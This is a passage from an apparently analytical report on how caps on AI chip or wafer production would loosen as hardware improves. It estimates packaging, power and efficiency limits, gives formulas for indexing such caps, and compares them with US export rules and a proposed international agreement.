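Large packages also bend when heated because their materials expand by different amounts. Intel has shown a test package 240 mm on each side, about 67 reticles in area, and Ahmad and colleagues saw severe warping in the sample on display. Large interposers, the bases that carry the dies, also fit poorly on round wafers. Only three square interposers of 14 reticles fit on a 300 mm wafer, and they cover about half of it. Rectangular panels would waste less area. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Feynman AI Chip Poised to Break the CoWoS Size Barrier* cites an analyst who expects TSMC to start mass production on panels in the second half of 2028.

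Cost may limit package size before engineering does. The four-die version of Rubin Ultra would have needed a package of 7.5 to 8 reticles, which lowered yield and raised cost, according to TrendForce. TSMC's 9.5-reticle package, planned for the same year, would have been large enough in principle. If Nvidia did cancel the design, the largest package TSMC can offer is a poor guide to the largest that customers will buy. Tom's Hardware expects the largest packages of the 2030s to cost about ten times as much as high-end ones from the mid-2020s.

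TSMC's dates can slip as well. TSMC (2025) scheduled SoW-X for 2027, but a year later it expected SoW-X in 2029. A four-die GPU may still arrive before then. In November 2026 Nvidia announced Rubin HPC, a chip for scientific computing due in 2028, with more than 50,000 CUDA cores, Nvidia's basic arithmetic units. Rubin has 28,672 on two dies, so Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces Rubin HPC GPU with 'record number of CUDA cores'* (2026) infers that Rubin HPC has four.

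Memory supply is another constraint. The 14-reticle package, with 20 HBM stacks, would use 2.5 times as many as Rubin, and AI chips already take up most of the world's HBM. But it would have two stacks per compute die, compared with four on Rubin, so the same supply of HBM could support twice as many compute dies if newer stacks are fast enough to supply them with data. TSMC projects that memory bandwidth per package will grow 34-fold while compute transistors grow 48-fold.

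### Power and heat

| | V100 | A100 | H100 SXM | B200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power limit, W | 300 | 400 | 700 | 1,000 |
| Dense 16-bit peak, trillion FLOP/s per watt | 0.42 | 0.78 | 1.41 | 2.25 |
| Energy per 16-bit operation, picojoules | 2.4 | 1.28 | 0.71 | 0.44 |

The energy figures divide the chip's whole power limit by its peak speed, so they include power used by memory and lost to leakage. Peak FLOP/s per watt grew by 26% a year from the V100 to the B200.

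*Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (Rahman, 2024), a data analysis for Epoch AI, found that efficiency grew faster, doubling every two years. The sample probably explains some of the difference, since Rahman looked at leading GPUs and TPUs. The most efficient chip on his list was Meta's MTIA, at up to 2.1 trillion FLOP/s per watt, ahead of the much faster H100.

If peak performance per chip keeps growing at 47% a year, power per chip has to rise by about 17% a year at Nvidia's rate of improvement in energy efficiency and by 5% at Rahman's. A flagship chip would then draw between 1.3 and 2.4 kW in 2030.

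Cooling systems can probably handle that. Ahmad and colleagues describe a TSMC test with about 1,400 mm² of heated silicon, somewhat less than the area of Rubin's compute dies. Metal cold plates with water flowing through them removed 1.9 to 2.3 kW from a package with a lid and 2.5 to 3 kW from one without. Raising the flow above 4 litres a minute hardly helped, because the paste between chip and plate had become the main limit on heat removal. TSMC then etched tiny pillars into the back of the silicon and ran water directly between them, which removed 5.3 kW at 8 litres a minute.

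Microsoft tried a similar method on a working Nvidia GPU and reduced its thermal resistance by 51 to 60%. Over six months, it recorded nine possible blockages in about 4,370 observations. Microsoft has not yet established how reliable the method is across a whole cluster.

### The limit of CMOS efficiency

CMOS is the transistor technology in practically all processors. Ho and colleagues estimated how efficient it could become by adding up the energy that transistors and wires would need for one 4-bit operation:

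**energy per operation = Q × N + C × L × N × V²**

Q is the energy for switching one transistor. Erasing a bit must release at least a few times 10⁻²¹ joules (the Landauer limit), and storing bits reliably takes 10 to 100 times more. The assumed range for Q is 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules. N, the number of transistors that switch, ranges from 30 to 3,000. The low end assumes a bare multiplier of 300 transistors, a tenth of which switch at a time. The second term is the energy for charging N wires, each with length L and capacitance C per metre, at a voltage V between 0.1 and 0.6 volts.

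Transistors and wires each use about 0.05 femtojoules per operation (1 femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules) when every quantity is set to the geometric midpoint of its range. Random draws from the full ranges give a geometric mean total of about 0.2 femtojoules, or 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule. This is higher than the sum of the two midpoint values because the larger term makes up most of the total in each draw.

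To compare this with the H100's 16-bit speed, they assumed that the energy of a multiplication grows with the square of the bit length. This gives a 16-bit limit of 2.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per joule, about 207 times the H100's efficiency. They estimated a 50% chance that improvement will end before that point. Their estimate has a standard deviation of a factor of five, so there is roughly a two-in-three chance that the limit lies between 40 and 1,000 times the H100's efficiency.

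The B200 has since used some of this headroom, leaving a factor of about 130. Using the rest would take 21 years at 26% growth a year, or between 14 and 15 years at 40%. Even if the true limit is five times lower, growth of 40% a year would not reach it until about 2034. The limit on CMOS efficiency is therefore unlikely to stop growth by 2030.

The estimate of the remaining headroom could be too low or too high. At 4 bits, the B200's headroom is a factor of about 520 instead of 130, because the model assumes that going from 16 to 4 bits cuts energy use by a factor of 16, while real chips save only a factor of four. But the model counts mainly the short wires inside the arithmetic units. Fetching one 16-bit number from external memory takes about 80 picojoules by Ho and colleagues' figures for current hardware, about as much as 500 16-bit operations, so data movement could halt progress earlier.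 The limit does not apply to quite different technologies, such as analog chips or reversible logic, which recovers energy that CMOS circuits lose as heat.

### Low and high paths to 2030

Growth may slow mainly because of limits in the silicon itself. In the industry's 2022 roadmap, which Ho and colleagues cite, the spacing between transistor gates falls only from 48 to 38 nm by 2037, although they think much smaller transistors are physically possible. Dies are already almost as large as they can be, and number formats that are down to 4 bits can't get much shorter. Packaging, stacking and better circuit designs could still sustain growth. Because packaging raises computing power per chip but not per wafer, growth per chip could continue even if growth per wafer slows.

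The two paths below start from Rubin in the third quarter of 2026 and end four years later. In both, the die area stays near 800 mm² and the yield stays at 72%.

| | Low path | High path |
|---|---|---|
| Process | A16 | A14 |
| Gain in transistor density | 1.27 | 1.38 |
| Gain in clock speed | none | 1.29 |
| Gain in 16-bit arithmetic per transistor | none | 1.5 |
| **Gain per wafer** | **1.27 (6% a year)** | **2.7 (28% a year)** |
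| 16-bit peak per wafer, quadrillion FLOP/s | about 118 | about 250 |
| Compute dies per chip | 4 | 10 |
| **Gain per chip** | **2.5 (26% a year)** | **13 (91% a year)** |
| 16-bit peak per chip, trillion FLOP/s | about 10,000 | about 53,000 |

On the low path, Nvidia uses A16's better transistors to save power instead of raising clock speed, and 16-bit performance per transistor stays flat, as it has since the H100. Four dies per chip is a modest assumption because Nvidia has already planned a four-die chip. If Nvidia stays with two dies, computing power per chip also grows by only 6% a year.

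The high path assumes that TSMC's speed claims are accurate and that arithmetic per transistor improves as fast as it did from the V100 to the H100. Custom HBM could provide a small part of that improvement. Nvidia would also have to fill a 14-reticle package within two years of its introduction. Such a chip would draw 3.4 kW if efficiency grows 40% a year, or 6.3 kW if it grows 26% a year. With that power spread over ten dies, the chip would produce less heat per square millimetre than the H100, so cost and packaging yield are more likely than cooling to make it impractical.

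Even on the high path, compute per wafer grows more slowly than its average rate since 2017. Reaching that path would require several simultaneous successes, and growth of 10 to 20% a year seems more likely. The range for chips is wide because compute per chip depends mostly on how many dies Nvidia puts in a package. At ten dies per chip, one wafer would supply only four or five chips, compared with about 23 Rubins.

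## How fast a fixed cap would loosen, and how it could be indexed

If chips keep improving at their past rate, a cap of one million AI chips a year will permit about 47 times as much computing power after ten years as at the start. A cap on wafers would loosen more slowly, about fourfold in ten years if computing power per wafer grows 15% a year. Either cap would still slow growth greatly, because the total computing power of newly made AI chips has recently risen about 2.5-fold a year. To keep the permitted computing power constant, a regulator would have to lower the cap as chips improve or set it in units of performance.

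### The loosening formula

Let N be the number of chips or wafers allowed each year, C₀ the computing power of each one when the cap begins, and g the loosening rate. Then

**permitted compute in year t = N × C₀ × (1 + g)^t**

**doubling time = ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + g)**

The permitted amount doubles every 1.8 years if it grows 47% a year, and every five years if it grows 15%. The actual increase comes in steps, because producers switch to a new chip every year or two. Two years without loosening may only mean that the next generation has not arrived.

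The computing power in use depends on several years of production. If chips retire after L years, the installed stock is the sum of the last L years' output. That sum is a geometric series, which gives

**installed stock = latest year's permitted compute × (1 + g)/g × (1 − (1 + g)^(−L))**

once the cap has been in force for L years. The treaty notes on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* put the life of AI chips at typically only a few years, so five years is a reasonable value for L. With no loosening, the stock then settles at five times the yearly output. With 47% loosening, it is only 2.7 times the latest year's output, because the older chips are so much weaker.

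Longer chip life matters more under a cap that does not loosen. If owners kept their chips for seven years instead of five, the stock would be 40% larger with constant output but only 9% larger with output growing 47% a year. A strict cap would also give owners a reason to keep old chips running.

At first, chips made before the cap would make up most of the stock. Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's output in 2026 alone at about 23 million H100-equivalents, which would take 23 years to produce under a constant limit of one million a year. In its first years, so strict a cap would mainly cause the stock to shrink as these older chips retired.

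### A cap of one million H100s

If a regulator had set the cap at one million chips a year when the H100 was current, the equivalent wafer cap would have been about 23,000 wafers a year, at 43 good packaged chips per wafer. That is about 0.6% of the 3.8 million wafers of 5 nm and below that, according to Epoch AI, foundries worldwide produced in 2025.

| Permitted per year, million H100-equivalents | One million chips, 16-bit | 23,000 wafers, 16-bit | One million chips, 8-bit | 23,000 wafers, 8-bit |
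|---|---|---|---|---|
| Producers make H100s | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Producers make B200s | 2.3 | 1.14 | 2.3 | 1.14 |
| Producers make Rubins | 4.0 | 2.0 | 8.8 | 4.4 |

The table assumes that die sizes and yields are equal. In less than four years, a fixed cap on chips would have come to allow four times as much 16-bit compute, and a fixed cap on wafers twice as much. The difference is entirely due to the B200's second die.

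### Ten years of loosening

The projections below start from a cap that permits one million H100-equivalents a year at 16 bits. For chips, the low growth rate comes from the low path to 2030, the middle rate is the average from the V100 to Rubin, and the high rate is the top of the measured range. For wafers, the low and high rates come from the two paths to 2030, and the middle rate, 15%, is the midpoint of the range that seems most likely.

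| Cap on | Yearly growth | Doubling time, years | Permitted in year 5, million | Permitted in year 10, million | Installed stock in year 10, million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, low | 26% | 3.0 | 3.2 | 10 | 34 |
| Chips, middle | 47% | 1.8 | 6.9 | 47 | 126 |
| Chips, high | 60% | 1.5 | 10.5 | 110 | 265 |
| Wafers, low | 6% | 11.9 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 8 |
| Wafers, middle | 15% | 5.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 16 |
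| Wafers, high | 28% | 2.8 | 3.4 | 12 | 38 |

We left out the high path for chips, which grows 91% a year, because that rate could not last ten years. Even if compute per wafer grew 28% a year, each chip would need about 110 dies of Rubin's size by the end of the decade-long period, and a wafer holds about 60.

The middle rates also imply bigger packages. If compute grows by 47% a year per chip and 15% per wafer, each chip uses 28% more silicon every year. Starting from Rubin's two dies, a chip would have about 23 dies after ten years. One million such chips would need over half a million wafers, more than Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD together used for AI chips in 2025. So a chip cap that looked strict at the start would by then hardly restrict silicon use. If designers stayed at two dies, the chip cap would loosen only as fast as the wafer cap.

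Without any cap, growth is much faster. Epoch AI estimates that newly added AI computing capacity has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) puts the historical growth of US computing power at about threefold a year. After three years at 2.5-fold growth, yearly output would be almost 16 times its starting level, while at the middle rates a chip cap would allow 3.2 times and a wafer cap 1.5 times.

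The 2.5-fold growth is roughly the product of 1.47-fold growth in computing power per chip and 1.7-fold growth in the number of chips. A cap on the number of chips removes only the second factor. On a logarithmic scale, it leaves 42% of the growth, while a wafer cap leaves 15% at the middle rate.

Output cannot keep growing 2.5-fold a year for long either, since ten years at that rate would multiply it by about 9,500. Shortages of money, electricity or memory could slow growth even without a law. If uncapped growth fell to 60% a year, a chip cap that loosened by 47% a year would make little difference, but a wafer cap would still keep output well below what it would be without a cap.

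### Which wafers count as AI wafers

A wafer cap needs a rule for deciding which wafers are for AI. Epoch AI has published two estimates, about 10% and about 12%, of the share of wafers that Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD used for accelerators in 2025. The estimates differ mostly because they divide by different totals. The 12% estimate uses an assumed lag of 16 weeks between making the logic dies and shipping the chip, so it divides by the wafers made worldwide from about September 2024 to August 2025, a total of 3.2 to 3.5 million. The 10% estimate uses an assumed lag of ten weeks and divides by production in calendar year 2025, which was higher. Both imply that roughly 400,000 wafers were used for AI.

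Which chips the rule covers matters much more. Both estimates include only four designers' accelerators and leave out the CPUs and network chips that AI data centres also need. Chiam and colleagues include those chips in their estimate of AI's share of TSMC's 3 nm output, which is just under 60% in 2026 and 86% in 2027. A regulator who set a quota using one definition and enforced it using another could easily be wrong by a large factor.

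A cap on all advanced wafers would avoid the question of which ones count as AI wafers, but it would barely restrain AI. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers' use of wafers rose from about 180,000 in 2024 to 380,000 in 2025, while total supply rose by half. If a law had frozen total supply at the 2024 level of 2.5 million, AI's use could still have doubled, with phone and PC makers giving up wafers. In the 3 nm family, if AI's share rose from 60% to 86%, the number of AI wafers would grow by over 40% with no growth in total output.

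Phones account for much of what remains. Chiam and colleagues expect smartphone chips to take 437,000 of TSMC's 3 nm wafers in 2026. A cap on all 3 nm wafers would let TSMC give a quarter of these to Nvidia. That would be enough for about 0.7 million more Rubins, or 2.8 million H100-equivalents at 16 bits, though Nvidia would also need the memory and packaging.

A definition based on the chip itself seems workable for now. According to the treaty notes on the book's website, inspectors can tell AI chips from phone chips by features such as large HBM capacity and matrix units, though designs will probably change. HBM is already an incomplete test, because Groq's accelerators don't use it and Huawei's 950PR probably doesn't either. Matrix units are harder to leave out of a competitive AI chip, but many PC graphics chips also have them, so the definition would need a performance threshold too.

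### How chipmakers would respond

The growth rates in the table come from a market without caps. A binding cap would change what designers try to improve.

Under a cap on chips, each chip sold would use one unit of the quota, however much silicon it contains, so designers would make packages bigger. Nvidia has reportedly backed away from the four-die Rubin Ultra, a decision that a cap could change. Without a cap, two packages with two dies each are about as good as one package with four, and easier to make, but under a cap the four-die version would provide twice as much computing power from the same quota.

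Nvidia could afford heavy packaging losses to make a four-die chip. The components of a two-die B200 cost about $6,400, so those of a four-die version would cost roughly $12,800. Even if half of the packages failed, the components would cost about $25,600 per working chip. That is less than the $30,000 to $40,000 that buyers pay for a B200, which has half the computing power. The failed packages would not count against the quota.

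A regulator could count compute dies instead of packages. Since Rubin's dies are close to the reticle limit, a die cap would loosen at about the same rate as a wafer cap, except that yield would not affect it.

A cap on wafers would encourage chipmakers to salvage more defective dies, but this could loosen the cap only once and by a limited amount. At a defect density of 0.1 per cm², raising the repairable share of an H100-sized die from 60% to 80% increases the yield from 72% to 85%, giving 18% more chips. Selling every die, however damaged, would give 39% more chips than the 72% yield, but a smaller increase in computing power.

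Moving production to the newest process would matter more. A Rubin wafer has almost twice the 16-bit computing power of a B200 wafer, so a company with a fixed number of wafers would stop using the 5 nm family for AI as soon as it could. Designers would also give more of each die to matrix units and raise power limits to run the dies faster, as Nvidia did with the GB200.

Companies could also move parts of a chip onto wafers that the cap does not count. According to Chiam and colleagues, AMD already divides its MI400 between two processes, with the compute dies at 2 nm and supporting dies at 3 nm. If a cap covered only the newest node, designers could move caches and connections to older wafers and fill the counted wafers with arithmetic units. This gain is also limited, because only the non-arithmetic parts can usefully move.

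### Whether less revenue would slow research

A cap could also slow the loosening by reducing the money available for research. The effect depends on how much of the industry's income comes from AI. In 2025, TSMC earned about $63.5 billion from its 3 and 5 nm wafers. Epoch AI estimates that the four large AI designers spent about $7 billion on logic wafers, or 11% of that amount. A strict cap that year would have left TSMC with nearly all the income that pays for new processes, although it would also have lost packaging orders. By 2027, when AI may take 86% of 3 nm output, the same cap would hurt TSMC much more.

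Nvidia depends on AI more than TSMC does. Its revenue in the quarter that ended in October 2026 was $115.8 billion. To keep revenue at that rate by selling one million chips a year, it would have to charge over $400,000 for each. Scarcity would raise prices, but probably not that far, so Nvidia would have less to spend on chip design.

There are two reasons not to rely on this effect. TSMC has published plans for processes and packages up to 2029, so a cut in research would mostly affect later chips. Scarcity would also make each improvement more valuable, since a company that cannot sell more chips can grow only by selling better ones. Growth would probably change little in the first three or four years and then slow, especially per wafer, because new process nodes are expensive. A mild cap, set near current production, would reduce research less but permit far more computing power from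 the start.

### Lowering the number as chips improve

The most direct form of indexing divides the original quota by the improvement since the cap began:

**N_t = N₀ × C₀ ÷ C_t**

Here C_t is the computing power per chip or wafer in production in year t. The formula keeps the total computing power permitted, N_t × C_t, equal to its starting value.

| Quota that permits the output of one million H100s | H100 | B200 | Rubin |
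|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, indexed at 16 bits | 1,000,000 | 440,000 | 247,000 |
| Chips, indexed at 8 bits | 1,000,000 | 440,000 | 113,000 |
| Wafers, indexed at 16 bits | 23,000 | 20,200 | 11,400 |
| Wafers, indexed at 8 bits | 23,000 | 20,200 | 5,200 |

Indexing lets regulators adjust the cap as the technology improves without amending the law. Inspectors still count chips or wafers, which is easier than measuring their computing performance.

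But a single C_t works poorly when companies make different chips. If the regulator bases it on the best chip on the market, a company that still makes H100s gets a quota of 247,000 chips, which provide only a quarter of the intended computing power. If the regulator uses last year's average, the quota is too high whenever a new generation arrives. For example, a quota based on the H100 would permit 2.3 times the intended computing power in the first year of B200 production. Giving each model its own weight solves both problems, though the cap then effectively becomes a limit on total performance.

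Someone also has to certify C_t. Manufacturers now publish peak speeds because high figures help sell chips. Under an indexed cap, a lower official figure would entitle them to a larger quota, so data sheets would become less trustworthy. A company might sell a chip with a low clock speed and raise the speed later with a software update.

The January 2026 export rule for H200-class chips offers a template for independent testing. The Bureau of Industry and Security requires a laboratory to confirm a chip's processing performance, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and connection speed before export. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial stake in the sale, and it may test a sample that it chooses from each batch. The exporter has to explain any change to a chip model's specifications since launch.

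Testing a sample suits mass-produced chips because they are nearly identical, but a test before sale cannot detect a later software update. A production cap would therefore have to rate each chip at the highest speed its hardware can reach, excluding only cores that the maker has permanently disabled. An international agreement would also need a laboratory that all the parties trust, and China would find it hard to accept the US rule's requirement that the laboratory have its headquarters in the United States.

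### Cutting the number by a fixed share each year

A simpler cap would shrink on a schedule. To cancel a loosening rate g, the yearly cut must be

**c = g ÷ (1 + g)**

To offset growth in computing power, a quota on chips would have to shrink by 32% a year if compute per chip grows 47% a year, and a quota on wafers by 13% a year if compute per wafer grows 15%. A fixed schedule of cuts requires no performance tests and lets companies know their quotas years in advance. It also avoids disputes about number formats, because nobody has to decide how powerful a chip is.

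The weakness is that the schedule depends on a forecast, and errors compound:

| Yearly cut | Actual growth | Permitted compute after ten years, start = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, 32% | 26% | 0.21 |
| Chips, 32% | 47% | 1.0 |
| Chips, 32% | 60% | 2.3 |
| Wafers, 13% | 6% | 0.44 |
| Wafers, 13% | 15% | 1.0 |
| Wafers, 13% | 28% | 2.9 |

Reviewing the cut every two or three years would prevent most of the error. If growth were 60% a year instead of 47%, the permitted amount would be only 29% too high after three years. But each review would reopen the negotiation, and the companies that had loosened the cap fastest would lose the most from a correction.

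A fixed annual cut works better for wafers than for chips. The table shows errors of similar size for both, but they have different causes. Growth in compute per wafer depends on processes that TSMC announces years ahead, so a regulator can anticipate faster growth. Compute per chip can jump within one product cycle if a designer adds dies, and a shrinking chip quota would encourage designers to do that. After ten years of 32% cuts, a quota of one million chips would fall to about 21,000, giving designers reason to make each chip as large as possible.

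### Writing the cap in units of performance

A regulator could also give up counting chips and limit total processing performance (TPP), the measure in US export rules:

**Σ (chips of each model × TPP of that model) ≤ quota**

One million H100s have a combined TPP of 15.8 billion. Under a quota of that size, companies could make one million H100s, 440,000 B200s, or any mixture with the same total. A package with four dies would use the same share of the quota whether it counted as one GPU or four. Designers could not fit more compute under the quota by enlarging packages, and the regulator would not have to revise the quota with each generation.

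The dispute would then be over which number format to use. If the quota counts each chip's highest TPP, as the export rules do, it would allow about 113,000 Rubins at 140,000 TPP each. At 16 bits, those Rubins would equal only about 460,000 H100s, so the supposedly constant cap would have tightened by more than half for a developer who needs 16-bit arithmetic.

Counting only 16-bit performance would be worse, since designers could keep adding units for shorter formats that would not count toward the cap. Counting the format with the highest TPP errs on the strict side, and a company can respond by leaving out units it does not need. Nvidia, for example, could permanently disable the GB300's additional 4-bit units, which would cut the chip's TPP by a third and allow 50% more chips under the same quota.

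Peak performance also leaves out memory and the links between chips, so a TPP cap would have missed much of the recent growth in capacity for AI agents. A second limit, on the total memory bandwidth of the chips made each year, would cover part of that growth. No limit on hardware can stop better software from making every permitted chip more useful.

For finished chips, a cap in TPP seems the best of the three methods, because it removes the incentive to build larger packages and needs no forecast. It is less suitable at the foundry, where the yield and the performance of the finished chips are not yet known. Wafer counts could instead serve as a check on the number of chips declared. If a foundry has processed enough AI wafers for 500,000 chips and the designer declares 300,000, inspectors would have to explain the difference. The treaty notes suggest a similar approach, with monitoring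 of HBM production, logic fabrication and later steps such as packaging, testing and server assembly.

### Existing and proposed limits

Governments and researchers have proposed limits measured in chips, TPP and H100-equivalents. The examples here restrict exports or holdings but don't limit total production, so they are useful mainly as models for choosing a cap's units and adjusting it.

The closest precedent for a cap in TPP is the US "diffusion rule" of January 2025, which set a quota on most countries' imports of advanced AI chips. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) described the quota as equivalent to 50,000 advanced GPUs per country, or 100,000 for governments that signed security arrangements with the United States. The law firm Perkins Coie gives the legal figure as 790 million TPP. That would cover almost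 exactly 50,000 H100s, but only about 22,000 B200s or 5,600 Rubins.

The AI Diffusion Rule focuses on total computing power because individual chips differ, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. Its exemption for small orders is also set in computing power, at up to 26.9 million TPP per buyer per calendar year, according to the unofficial copy of the rule in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025). This was about 1,700 H100s at the time and would be about 190 Rubins.

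The rule did not set quotas for future years because, as the Bureau of Industry and Security explained in *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), security needs, geopolitics and the industry were all changing. So the quota adjusted automatically for better chips, but its total remained open to political decision. This approach was never tested. Tom's Hardware's *America’s AI chip rules keep changing* reports that the Trump administration announced the rule's withdrawal just before it was to take effect in May 2025, and pulled back a planned replacement in March 2026.

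The January 2026 rule for exports to China uses a ratio instead of a fixed quota. Exports of each chip model may not exceed half of what the maker has shipped to customers in the United States since launch. The Bureau of Industry and Security measures this by shipments in the rule's introduction and by aggregate TPP in the regulation itself, but both give the same limit for a single model with constant specifications.

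CNAS estimates that the ratio allowed exports equal to about 890,000 H200s in January 2026. In *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* (2026), IAPS, an AI policy think tank, expects the limit to rise by about 150,000 a quarter at first and then level off as American buyers move to newer chips. A limit tied to an ageing model thus stops growing even if no formula requires it to. As CNAS points out, the American lead will widen if the limit stays in place while US computing power triples each year.

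Applying the same ratio to newer models would undo this. McGuire calculates in *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China* that a cap of half of US sales could allow about one million H200s, or 2.5 million GB300s if the government extended the rule to Blackwell. At 16 bits, the total would rise from 1 million to 6.3 million H100-equivalents, although the legal ratio would stay at 50%. The number of chips and the speed of each chip would both rise by a factor of about 2.5.

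Bloomberg's *US Mulls Capping Nvidia H200 Sales at 75,000 per Chinese Buyer* (2026) reports that officials also discussed simply counting chips, with AMD's MI325 chips counting toward the same limit. This is reasonable for chips of similar speed, but the 2026 rule admits any chip with a TPP below 21,000, a third more than the H200's. If a limit of 75,000 chips were applied to Rubins, it would permit about 300,000 H100-equivalents.

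In a letter to the Commerce Secretary, the chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) proposed indexing the limit on each chip to China's own production. China could buy only chips slightly better than the best it can make in quantity. The threshold would cover processing performance, performance density, connection speed and memory bandwidth, and the government would reset it after a yearly intelligence assessment. The chairman also proposed keeping China's total computing power at or below 10% of the American total, to prevent what the letter calls "death by a thousand sub-threshold chips".

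That 10% limit keeps China's relative position constant, but in absolute terms it could loosen faster than any cap in the projections above. If US computing power triples each year, so does the amount the limit permits. A relative limit is useful to a government that wants to stay ahead of a rival, but it does not limit the world's computing power unless the US total is also capped.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) goes furthest in restricting what owners may do with chips, but does not cap production. The draft agreement, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would track new chips from the factory and prohibit concentrations of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. It would also ban AI training runs above a set amount of computation, for example 10²⁴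 operations. According to the notes on the book's website, chip production should continue because the chips have large benefits when their use is monitored, but a ban on all new AI chips would be an alternative if monitoring production and preventing smuggling proved infeasible.

The draft's limit, measured in H100-equivalents, stays constant as chips improve. It allows sixteen H100s, seven B200s or, at 16 bits, three Rubins. At 8 bits it allows only one Rubin, so the number of chips allowed depends on the number format. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If performance per dollar keeps growing by 40% a year, the same computing power will cost less than $100,000 by 2030, and far more people will be able to afford a cluster above the limit.
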